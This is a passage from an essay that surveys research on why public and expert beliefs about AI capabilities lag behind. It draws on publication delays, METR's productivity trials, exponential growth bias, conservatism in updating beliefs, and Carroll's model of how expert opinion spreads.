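λ runs from 0, where a person judges the AI on its own terms, to 1, where they judge it exactly as they would a human. When λ is above 0, people take failure at an easy task as a sign of low ability and success at a hard one as a sign of brilliance. The experiments confirmed this distortion and showed that it could lead people to choose wrongly about whether to use the AI. Someone who happened to see ChatGPT fail an easy sum would have rated it below the average adult, even though it was better.

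Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect outside the laboratory, with a chatbot that gave parenting advice. Among equally unhelpful answers, those less like what a person would have said reduced trust in the chatbot more, and people who saw them were less inclined to use it afterwards. They suggest that making AI seem human can backfire because it encourages people to apply human standards to it.

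*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers both people who infer too much from strong benchmark results and people who infer too little. On the second group, it cites 2015 experiments in which people who had watched a forecasting program avoided using it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. These experiments predate language-model chatbots, so unfamiliarity with language models can't fully explain why people infer too little.

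### The jagged frontier

In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave this unevenness its usual name, the "jagged frontier", meaning the uneven line between tasks that AI can and can't do. They ran a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. On tasks the model could handle, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with AI worked about a quarter faster and produced better results. Another task looked about as hard to a consultant, but the researchers had chosen it because it was just beyond GPT-4's abilities. On that task, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

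The line has moved a long way since then. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews where AI has overtaken human experts. On a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model at the time scored 39%. Models passed the experts within roughly a year. Where AI overtook experts, it usually went from well below their level to matching or exceeding it in one to two years. A consultant who learned in 2023 which tasks to keep away from AI would therefore have to learn it again.

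But AI is still much better at some tasks than others. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison in machine-learning research in which AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours each, the humans scored twice as high as the AI. Someone who had seen only the two-hour results would have wrongly expected the AI to win over 32 hours too. They also cite a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks. The machine-learning comparison dates from 2025 at the latest, and agents have since improved greatly at long tasks, although they still fell short of an employee in Epoch AI's office tests.

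People's experience of AI also depends on their own skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a workplace where AI assistance raised productivity by 15% on average and by up to 30% for less experienced staff, because it helped beginners work more like the best performers. In another company, a chatbot spoke to customers first and passed the interested ones on to 40 sales agents. The skilled agents benefited more, while the weaker ones became slower because the chatbot had removed the easy cases. Two colleagues could therefore give different but accurate accounts of the same tool.

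### What heavy users miss

The people who use AI most know the current models, pay for the better ones and have seen agents finish long tasks. But they too see only part of what AI does, so simply trusting their judgment isn't enough. The most impressed group Karpathy describes uses the best agents for programming, mathematics and research, where progress has been fastest. A programmer who has watched an agent do three days' work in an hour may expect the same for a school timetable or a planning appeal.

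Heavy users also stop giving AI the tasks it does badly. A hypothetical programmer tries an agent on ten kinds of task. It succeeds 95% of the time on six of them and 40% of the time on the other four, or 73% overall. After a month she delegates only the first six, so she now sees it succeed 95% of the time. This is a sensible way to use the agent, but she will overrate it when she advises someone whose job consists of the other four. If she never tries those four again, her view of how well AI does them may also become outdated, and a year later she may underrate it.

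People who trust AI can also miss its mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers that covered 936 occasions when they used generative AI. The more confident they were in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. Someone who checks less will find fewer errors, and may take that as a reason to check even less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* cites an experiment in which unreliable AI advice made people three times less accurate and twice as confident. The participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* overestimated how much AI helped them with simple tasks. So frequent use doesn't guarantee that people judge AI accurately, and the users of Claude who say that AI could already do half their work may be overestimating what it can do, even in their own jobs.

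### When an easy mistake matters

In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, ChatGPT beat the average adult despite making silly mistakes. This suggests that people can mostly ignore such mistakes when judging how capable a model is overall. The mistakes still matter to someone who has to decide whether to use the answers without checking them.

A teacher who has time to check only half of a capable pupil's answers to 414 problems can check the harder half and expect to find most of the mistakes. ChatGPT made more than 70 errors on such a set, but they were spread evenly over easy and hard problems, so the same method would have missed about half of them. When an AI fails at an easy problem, it is a sign that checking only its answers to the harder ones won't catch most of its errors.

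The way a model answers does little to help users find its errors. Margondai and colleagues report that the confidence levels language models give are mostly between 80% and 100%, whether or not their answers are right. That research is from 2024, but GPT-6.2 Astra's tendency to guess when it lacks an answer suggests that the problem remains.

Nguyen and Fithian found that models tend to succeed or fail consistently when they repeat a task, so one failure is fairly good evidence that the same model will fail at that task again. It is much weaker evidence about other tasks, and weaker still about other models. A pharmacist who catches a chatbot confusing two doses has a good reason not to let it answer patients unsupervised, even if it can pass the pharmacy exam, but she has learned very little about whether an agent could reorganize her stock records.

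## How news, research and chatbots pass on old evidence

The pharmacist who caught a chatbot confusing two doses might turn to research and news to find out what else AI can and can't do. Researchers can only test models that exist when they run a study, though, and readers may hear of the results long afterwards. In between, the researchers write a paper, reviewers assess it, a journal publishes it, reporters summarize it and other people repeat the summaries, and the evidence gets older at each step.

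### The age of the models in published studies

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured the first part of this delay in 1,845 papers that tested language models and came out between 2023 and November 2026. The median time from the release of the newest model in a paper to the paper's appearance online was 474 days, or nearly 16 months. Of the 711 papers from 2026 that Gabashvili could check, 97% came out after the developer had released a newer model.

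Journals cause only part of this delay. Gabashvili found the dates when journals received the manuscripts of 545 articles. The tested model was typically already 299 days old by then, and publication took another 137 days. Even if journals published everything on the day it arrived, readers would typically be learning about models that were ten months old. In preprints, which researchers post without waiting for peer review, the tested models had a median age of 228 days in 2026, compared with 569 days in journal articles.

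The median age in this sample more than doubled after 2023. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and nobody could publish a study of a two-year-old chatbot in 2023. Gabashvili also found most of the earlier papers through existing reviews and most of the later ones through new searches, which may account for some of the difference.

In medicine the delay is about as long. Gabashvili cites Kim and colleagues, who found a median delay of 14.2 months in 5,343 medical papers, and the health papers in Gabashvili's own sample had the same median. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 5,775 papers whose titles or abstracts named a model. The average age of the models in those papers rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in spring 2026. The median age was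 21 months in randomized trials, the kind of study doctors usually trust most, and three months in preprints.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. They found that 62% of the randomized trials tested a model family whose developer had stopped updating it, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other papers. But that comparison includes only 22 trials, and it can't rule out slow research as a cause, because a family counts as recent for as long as its developer keeps releasing versions. A trial that used a two-year-old version of GPT-4 could look up to date, and readers often can't check, because half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version.

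Reviews that combine many studies add more delay. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a systematic review takes 67 weeks on average from registration to publication. For *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, researchers searched the literature in January 2025 and were still sorting the 761 articles in September. Nearly three-quarters of those articles dated from 2024, so given the typical delay, most of the models in them would have come out in 2023 or earlier. Readers may well take 761 articles as the strongest evidence available, which they may be for those models but not for newer ones.

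Studies of old models can still be useful. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, found that the newest model in each was typically about nine months old, but warns against treating older research as obsolete. For example, Dreyfuss and Raux tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, but their main finding was about how people judge AI, which probably changes more slowly than AI does. Problems arise when someone uses an old test to support a claim about what AI can do today.

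### How one model becomes "AI"

Readers could correct for the delay if they knew which model the researchers had tested and when. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models and estimated that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18% gave the date of the test.

One paper describes an invented but realistic case. Researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, on medical cases without letting it reason step by step or search the web. They write in their abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and the weekend headline is that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads the headline reasonably concludes that AI can't diagnose patients, because neither the headline nor the abstract mentions the model or its settings.

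Gringras and Salahshoor also used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index to compare the tested models with the best ones available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. If that is right, many studies are already behind when the tests are run. But for most papers they had to estimate the test date. In the 746 papers that stated it, the gap was only 3.5 points, or about three months. This may be because researchers who report dates choose newer models, or because the estimates for the other papers overstate the gap.

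### METR's trial of experienced developers

One of the most widely repeated findings about AI and work came from METR, the nonprofit that developed the time horizon measure. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of about five years on a large open-source project, meaning software that anyone can read and help improve. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, the researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

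METR wanted to know how much AI changed the time a task took:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative S means AI saved time. METR adjusted the comparison for how hard the developers had expected each task to be. It also asked the developers and outside experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time per task with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
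| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. The size of the slowdown was quite uncertain, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the developers already knew them well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that their result didn't rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models speeding up the same people on the same work.

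METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less. Both confidence intervals included no effect and a small slowdown. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% time saving for the whole sample.

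METR called these figures very weak evidence because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on three of them and save nothing on the rest. Across all ten, AI would save her 15% of her time. If she keeps those three out of the experiment, METR will measure no saving.

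The lower pay, $50 an hour, probably made developers choosier too. Some also ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. METR concluded that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but couldn't tell how much more.

METR has since considered other designs, such as shorter and better-paid experiments or giving everyone the same tasks, and has tried a questionnaire. In May, METR (2026) reported that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents also thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, a month in which METR's trial was measuring a slowdown. The respondents were not the trial's participants, and this question was about value rather than speed, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust such answers. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the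 lowest estimates of value of any group.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) gives better evidence than either the trial or the questionnaire on what happens in companies. It compared 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the firms' output rose by less because people spent longer reviewing code when agents were used. So a programmer and a customer of the same firm could disagree about whether AI had sped anything up. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports, likewise found that the effects are often positive but depend on what researchers measure.

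### The 19% figure after the follow-up

METR published its first result within weeks of the last tasks, far faster than most researchers do. The finding grew old mainly after publication, while other people kept repeating it.

| Date | Event | Time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Developers do the tasks | up to 4 months |
| July 2025 | METR publishes the slowdown | 5 months |
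| February 2026 | METR publishes the follow-up | 12 months |
| July 2026 | A Chinese web portal runs the slowdown as news | 17 months |
| October 2026 | A research paper cites the slowdown | 20 months |

The news item was Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026; "Writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%"). It describes the trial accurately but leaves out when the trial took place, which versions of Claude the developers used, and the follow-up from five months earlier. The only hint of the date is in the web address of METR's original article, at the bottom of the page. A blog post, *AI Makes Developers 19% Slower* (2026), dated the result to February 2026, which made it look seven months newer than it was.

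Researchers kept citing the figure too. *AI-driven Software Development* (June 2026) presents it as an important counterpoint to studies that found gains, and *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (October 2026) lists it among mixed findings on productivity. These citations are fair, since the trial did find a slowdown and nobody has shown that its result was wrong for early 2025. But a manager deciding whether to buy this year's tools could easily think the figure answers that question.

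Some people made the opposite mistake and treated the follow-up as proof that AI makes developers 18% faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), an April blog post, points out that METR had not said this. The people it corrects used newer evidence than Sina did, but ignored METR's warning about that evidence.

Corrections also reach fewer people than the original claim. The blogger who wrote Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* remembered seeing the first result "all over the place", but came across the February update only some time later. The article *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* was revised in October 2026 to mention that METR's later estimates were inconclusive, but its headline still sounds certain.

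Vonk (2026), in *What AI code costs you after it is written*, suggests using the 2025 trial only as evidence that developers can't reliably judge their own speed. That seems the best use of it now, though the trial had just 16 participants, most of whom were new to the editor they used.

Newer findings also take time to reach the public. Chen and Stratton finished the first version of their paper in January 2026 and revised it in August. In October, the technology site Slashdot covered Ars Technica's report on the paper in *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). Its readers learned of a "recent study" whose result had first appeared nine months earlier.

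### What chatbots know about AI

People who ask a chatbot what AI can do now, instead of checking the dates of studies, may also get an outdated answer. A model learns from data that ends at its training cutoff, and its developer usually releases it some months later. Without a web search, it has little or no information about newer models, and may present the newest one in its training data as the latest. The voice version of ChatGPT that Willison described had a cutoff five months before OpenAI released its first models that reason step by step, so it could have given a confident summary of the best AI systems without mentioning that approach.

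A chatbot's information about AI is probably even older than its training cutoff suggests, because people keep writing about a model long after its release. Given the delays Gabashvili measured, training a chatbot on every paper published in 2025 would give it information mostly about models from early 2024 or before.

Direct tests of what chatbots tell people about current AI are hard to find, but a medical study offers a comparison. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy and User Trust?* (2026) tested several models on the same questions about a medical guideline that changed in June 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3, whose training data extended past that date, got more than 90% right. GPT-3.5 Turbo and a version of Llama 2, with earlier cutoffs, did worse. The newer models are also stronger in general, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. But a model cannot work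 out by reasoning alone what a guideline says, or which AI models have been released, if the information appeared after its training data ended.

Web search helps, but the chatbot's answer then depends on the pages it finds. If someone asks whether AI speeds up programmers, a search might turn up Sina's item from July 2026. An answer based on it would cite a recent page but describe tools from early 2025.

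Chatbots may also be too favourable to AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked language models for advice on investments, courses of study, careers and start-up ideas. AI appeared in most of the recommendation lists, usually in first place. The models also overestimated salaries for AI jobs by more than for closely matched jobs outside AI. Favouring AI as a field is different from overrating current systems, and a chatbot could advise a student to go into AI while underrating what those systems can do.

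### Early sources and independent ones

AI companies learn about a new model first because they test it before release. But they also profit if people think well of it, so readers have reason to discount their announcements. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that public trust in the institutions managing AI is uneven.

Readers can discount a company's claims without ignoring them. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) mentions the company's own estimate that AI can speed up some tasks by 80%, based on records of how people use Claude. That estimate suits Anthropic, and it is hard to check because nobody assigned people at random to work with or without AI. But the page is mainly about a randomized trial with 52 developers, in which those who had AI help understood the material less well, except when they used AI for explanations instead of having it do the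 work. Anthropic had little commercial reason to publish that result, which makes it somewhat easier to believe.

Independent evidence takes longer to arrive for some questions than for others. Artificial Analysis published scores for GPT-6 Astra in the same month that OpenAI released it, so buyers who want to compare models on standard tests don't have to rely on the companies for long. Finding out whether a model helps people do their jobs takes much longer, because researchers have to recruit participants and watch them work. Even METR, which was quick, needed about five months from the first task to publication. For the models released this autumn, the independent evidence on real work consists mostly of small tests such as Epoch AI's.

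Independent researchers also depend on companies for access. Chen and Stratton got their data from Jellyfish, which sells analytics to software teams. Jellyfish checked their manuscript only for confidential information. METR had to leave out much of what it saw at Anthropic. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an index of how much AI developers disclose about their models. The index's average score has fallen from 58 to 40. If companies reveal less, outsiders will find it harder to check early claims, and readers will wait longer before they can trust those claims.

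### Interim updates to an official report

Governments face the same delay when they commission reviews of the evidence. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl later explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one edition a year wasn't enough, so they were adding shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first update, on 15 October 2025, covered capabilities and what they mean for risk. The second, on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards (International AI Safety Report press release, 2025).

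Without the first update, policymakers would have waited thirteen months for a new official account of what AI could do, until the second full edition in February 2026. The update helped by splitting that into waits of nine months and four. But even at the old doubling time of seven months, the length of task that AI agents could manage would have more than doubled during the first wait. The February edition also went out of date quickly, because Claude Opus 4.6 came out that month with an estimated time horizon more than twice its predecessor's.

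Interim updates only help people who know which version they are reading. The Australian government's page for the International AI Safety Report's *First key update* (2025) lists a publication date of 15 October 2025 and a page update on 1 June 2026. An official who noticed only the later date would think the evidence was more than seven months newer than it is.

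## Why people revise their beliefs too little

An official who reads a new edition of a safety report the day it comes out may still revise their beliefs too little. Psychologists and economists have studied this problem since the 1960s, mostly by asking people about coloured balls, loans, inflation or epidemics. Researchers have tested only two of the main explanations on beliefs about AI: people underestimate exponential growth, and they resist conclusions they don't like. One business researcher, Nathan Meikle, did most of those tests. The other explanations come from research on other subjects and may not apply to beliefs about AI.

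### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every period, as METR's time horizon roughly has. Exponential growth bias is the tendency to imagine such growth as much closer to a straight line. In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a fast-growing series, such as a pollution index, and asked them to continue it by intuition. The series followed

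y = e^(bx)

where x counts the periods and b sets the speed, so the true growth factor per period is e^b. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, explain that people answered as if the factor were α·e^(βb), with α at 1 or a little above and β usually below 0.2. A perfect forecaster would have 1 for both.

With α at 1 and β at 0.2, people perceive five doublings as one. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in a year, but someone who extrapolated this way would expect growth of about 60%. As the paper's title suggests, showing people longer series didn't improve their extrapolations. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers fell instead of rose, and about a quarter of those who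 saw falling numbers got them right.

The bias also appears in household finances. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, used old American surveys that asked people to estimate the total they would repay on a $1,000 purchase over 12 monthly instalments, and the interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 might say 20%. The real annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month. Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even than otherwise similar households. But they didn't have more long-term debt relative to income, as Levy and Tasoff (2015) note in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*. Stango and Zinman had predicted both patterns from their theory, which makes it less likely that the measure simply picks out people who are bad with money.

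### What the pandemic studies corrected

In March 2020, US coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days. Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans to guess the number of cases on each of the past five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average people underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

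A three-sentence warning that cases kept doubling made people's guesses more accurate. In another experiment, participants knew the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, and had to predict the number 15 days ahead. Those who worked it out in five three-day steps gave final figures 173% higher than those who estimated it directly. In both experiments, the people who got help also supported social distancing more. The same step-by-step method can be used for AI. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, five doublings give 80, 160, 320, 640 and 1,280 hours, and would take 18 months at the current pace.

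How the numbers are presented also affects how well people extrapolate them. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people badly underestimated epidemic curves on ordinary charts, even though the pandemic was in the news every day. They came much closer on logarithmic charts, where each tenfold increase takes up the same height. METR's logarithmic chart may therefore be easier to extrapolate than a list of hours.

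People also underestimate how much a change in growth rate matters. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked people how many cases a slower spread would avoid. Depending on the wording, 66% or 76% gave a smaller number than their own growth estimates implied. People did better when asked how much time a slower spread would gain. The change in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months may similarly sound like just a technical revision.

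But correcting the mistake may not change what people do. Tranter and Vittert (2020), in *Understanding Exponential Growth Amid Pandemic*, surveyed people in Chile, China, Italy and the United States. Those who understood exponential growth were no more likely to keep their distance from others. Lammers and colleagues had measured whether people supported distancing, which is easier than practising it.

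### Tests on beliefs about AI

For the doctoral dissertation *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), Meikle asked 213 Americans in September 2017 when computers or robots had become, or would become, able to do various tasks. Meikle counted four of the tasks as already done.

| Task | Done | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
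| Beat a professional poker player | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

Most people's beliefs were therefore outdated, at least by Meikle's dates. But the answers don't show that exponential growth bias was the reason, because someone who hadn't heard about that year's poker match would have answered the same way. The cancer date is also debatable, since one successful trial at one hospital is a lenient standard for "able to".

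Meikle measured the bias itself by asking another 455 people to guess, without a calculator, what $1 in a bank would become after 20 years. At 10% interest, 61% of them guessed too low, and at 50% nearly everyone did. At 100%, the right answer is just over $1 million, and the typical guess was roughly 2% of that. Meikle also reports that errors got larger as growth got faster, but he measured them in dollars, so they were almost bound to grow as the right answers did.

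Meikle gave 388 people questions that AI experts had answered in earlier surveys, and found that they did not expect milestones later than the experts did. He had predicted that they would, as they should if this bias governed beliefs about AI.

| Milestone | Probability | Non-specialists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 50% | 2040 | 2045 |
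| The same | 90% | 2055 | 2075 |
| AI passes for human in an hour of typed conversation | 50% | 2030 | 2040 |
| The same | 90% | 2050 | 2075 |

The expert surveys were several years older, so some of those experts may have moved their predictions earlier by 2018. Even so, the same kind of online sample that gave future dates for tasks AI had already done also expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did. People can name a year without extrapolating a trend, perhaps because they remember a film or a headline, so exponential growth bias may have very little effect on such answers. It seems more likely to matter when someone starts from a figure they know and tries to update it.

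Meikle later published two experiments with Bryan Bonner as *Unaware and Unaccepting*, which the University of Kansas announced in *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024). In the announcement, Meikle puts the value of a penny doubled 64 times at more than $184 billion, but the correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. The error may be Meikle's or the university's.

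### Conservatism

In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, and called this conservatism. In his best-known example there are two bags of poker chips. One is 70% red and 30% blue, and the other is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips from it, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the chance that this is the mostly red bag at between 70% and 80%, but it is about 97%.

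Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives a much higher answer. Each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so the odds are

(7/3)^(8 − 4) ≈ 30 to 1

or 97%. People treated strong evidence as if it were fairly weak.

Other psychologists found the opposite, that people jump to conclusions from tiny samples. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, describe how Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reconciled the two results in 1992. People focus on how striking the evidence is and pay too little attention to how much of it there is. Suppose a coin lands on heads either 70% or 30% of the time. Four heads in five flips looks convincing, and 32 heads in 60 looks weak. But the 60 flips are better evidence that the coin favors heads, because they include four more heads than tails, while the five flips include only three more.

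Evidence about AI often takes the same two forms. A video of a chatbot failing at something simple is striking, but it is only one observation, like a single coin flip. A modest improvement across a few hundred tasks is much stronger evidence, though it is dull to read about. If the coin results also apply to AI, people will remember the video. Nobody seems to have run Edwards's experiment with AI results in place of poker chips, though it would be cheap to do.

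### Fast-changing and stable settings

In Edwards's example, the bag never changes. Massey and Wu studied a case closer to AI, where people have to notice that the world has changed. Forty people at the University of Chicago watched a computer draw balls from a mostly red bin. Before any draw, the computer might switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. After each of ten draws, people estimated the probability that the switch had happened. They knew how likely a switch was (from 2% to 20% per draw) and how different the bins were.

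People in this experiment reacted too little in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the common summary that "people react too little in fast-changing settings and too much in stable ones" overstates the result. When switches were common and the bins very different, a blue ball should have raised the probability by 23 percentage points, but people raised it by about 12. When switches were rare and the bins similar, the right increase was under 6 points, and people raised it by about 2. The shortfall in points was larger in the fast-changing setting, though it was slightly smaller as a share of the right increase.

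The model that Massey and Wu fitted to all the answers supports their conclusion better. It implies that people treated rare switches as more likely than they were and common ones as less likely, as if every setting changed at a moderate rate. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* reports that the same kind of model fitted data from another 30 people well. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011), Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found that people forecasting from a series of past figures reacted too much to errors in stable series and too little in unstable ones. They lost more accuracy in the stable series.

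On this account, underreaction should be worst when conditions change fast and signals are precise. AI capabilities change fast, which makes underreaction the main danger, but most signals about them are imprecise. One person's afternoon with a chatbot is a noisy signal, and even METR's estimates can have error ranges of more than tenfold. Working habits change slowly, so people may overreact to news about them. That could help explain why a head teacher might underrate what AI can do today but expect schools to be unrecognizable in two years.

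Companies can react too little or too much to signs of change. Massey and Wu mention the bicycle maker Schwinn, which dismissed the mountain bike as a fad in the late 1970s and lost its lead in the American market. About a decade later, Xerox moved considerable resources into a new X-ray method of making chips because Japanese manufacturers seemed to be switching to it, but the switch never happened.

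### A model of the lag

The economist Christopher Carroll published a simple model in 2003 of how expert opinion reaches the public. In each period a share s of people come across the current expert view, for instance in a newspaper, and adopt it. Everyone else keeps the view they already had, so

average view now = s × expert view now + (1 − s) × average view last period

Just after each round, a share s of people hold a current view, s(1 − s) hold one that is a period old, s(1 − s)² hold one that is two periods old, and so on. The mean age of a belief is then

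(1 − s)/s periods

Carroll compared surveys of American households with surveys of professional forecasters, and estimated that s, the share of people who update their beliefs each quarter, is about 0.27 for inflation. That makes the average belief 0.73/0.27 = 2.7 quarters old, or about 8 months.

Nobody has measured s for AI, so applying this figure to time horizons is only an illustration. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, someone whose belief is of average age underestimates it by a factor of 2^(8.1/3.6), or about 4.8. If it doubles every seven months, the factor is about 2.2. The table shows how much people would vary around that average.

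| Age of belief | Share of people | Horizon too low by, if it doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 27% | not too low | not too low |
| 3 months | 20% | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 14% | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 11% | 5.7 times | 2.4 times |
| A year or more | 28% | at least 10 times | at least 3.3 times |

In a staff meeting of twenty people, five or six would be up to date and about as many would be at least a year behind. All of them could truthfully say they were repeating what experts thought.

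The result depends heavily on s, the share of people who update their beliefs each quarter. If half did, the average belief would be three months old and too low by a factor of 1.8 at the faster pace. If only a tenth did, it would be 27 months old and too low by a factor of about 180.

Two surveys that repeated their questions allow a crude check of Carroll's figure of 0.27 a quarter. Over about nine months, the public group in the LEAP panel raised its rating of AI's importance in 2040 by 0.07 levels. The experts had started 0.68 levels higher, so Carroll's equation puts s below 0.04 a quarter. In Anthropic's surveys, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 rose by 5 points in five weeks, from a starting gap of 52 points with Anthropic's staff. This implies an s of about 0.23 a quarter, close to Carroll's figure, but it was the largest change among many questions.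 Both questions are also about the future, where people can disagree with experts without being out of date. So 0.27 could be far too high for some beliefs about AI and about right for others.

The model assumes that experts are up to date, but forecasting records give reason to doubt this. Any delay in updating experts' beliefs adds to the delay in updating the public's. If the expert view were three months old when people adopted it, the factor of 4.8 would become 8.5.

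It also assumes that people who update go all the way, whereas Edwards found that they go only part of the way. The average change is the same whether 27% of people move the whole distance or everyone moves 27% of it, so averages can't show which is happening. One good article may be enough to bring a colleague up to date if Carroll is right, but the colleague will need several if Edwards is right.

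People could in principle avoid the lag by extrapolating. Someone who remembers the horizon from eight months ago, and knows that it doubles every 3.6 months, can multiply the old figure by 4.8. Someone who extrapolated by intuition, like Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, would multiply it by about 1.4, and their estimate would be too low by a factor of 3.5.

### Good reasons to revise slowly

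Revising beliefs slowly is sometimes reasonable, because keeping up takes time. Economists call it rational inattention when people choose to ignore information that takes more effort to follow than it is worth. Roth and Wohlfahrt (2018) point out that models of this kind predict that households will largely ignore the outlook for the whole economy, since their own circumstances matter much more to them. A florist who read about AI for two hours a month would spend three working days a year on it, and might learn only a better way to write invoices.

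The florist has to guess what the information is worth before seeing it. Someone who believes that AI changes slowly has little reason to check, and without checking they won't find out that it has sped up. News coverage can partly make up for this. Carroll found that households' inflation expectations were closer to the professionals' when newspapers wrote more about inflation. Americans hear much more about AI than they did in 2022, so s may have risen for AI too.

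Past hype is another good reason for caution. In a conversation included in Meikle's dissertation, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, said self-driving cars probably wouldn't drive 90% of the miles in the United States until 2025 or 2030. He considered this more pessimistic than most experts' forecasts. Meikle took it as a sign that the public would be surprised. At the end of 2026, self-driving cars drive nowhere near 90% of those miles, so the people who doubted the experts have so far been right.

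Bayes' rule can show how much such a record should count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school secretary thinks there is a 20% chance that AI can draw up the timetable. A company then announces that its product can. If the company would make that announcement 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it isn't, the secretary's estimate should rise to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

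People are right to barely change their beliefs in response to that announcement. If the news comes instead from an independent tester who would wrongly report success only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives a probability of 69%. Scepticism becomes a mistake when people distrust everyone else's evidence as much as they rightly distrust companies' evidence. This may well be part of why outdated beliefs about AI persist, but that is a guess, because surveys of what people believe rarely ask where they heard it.

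### Unwelcome conclusions

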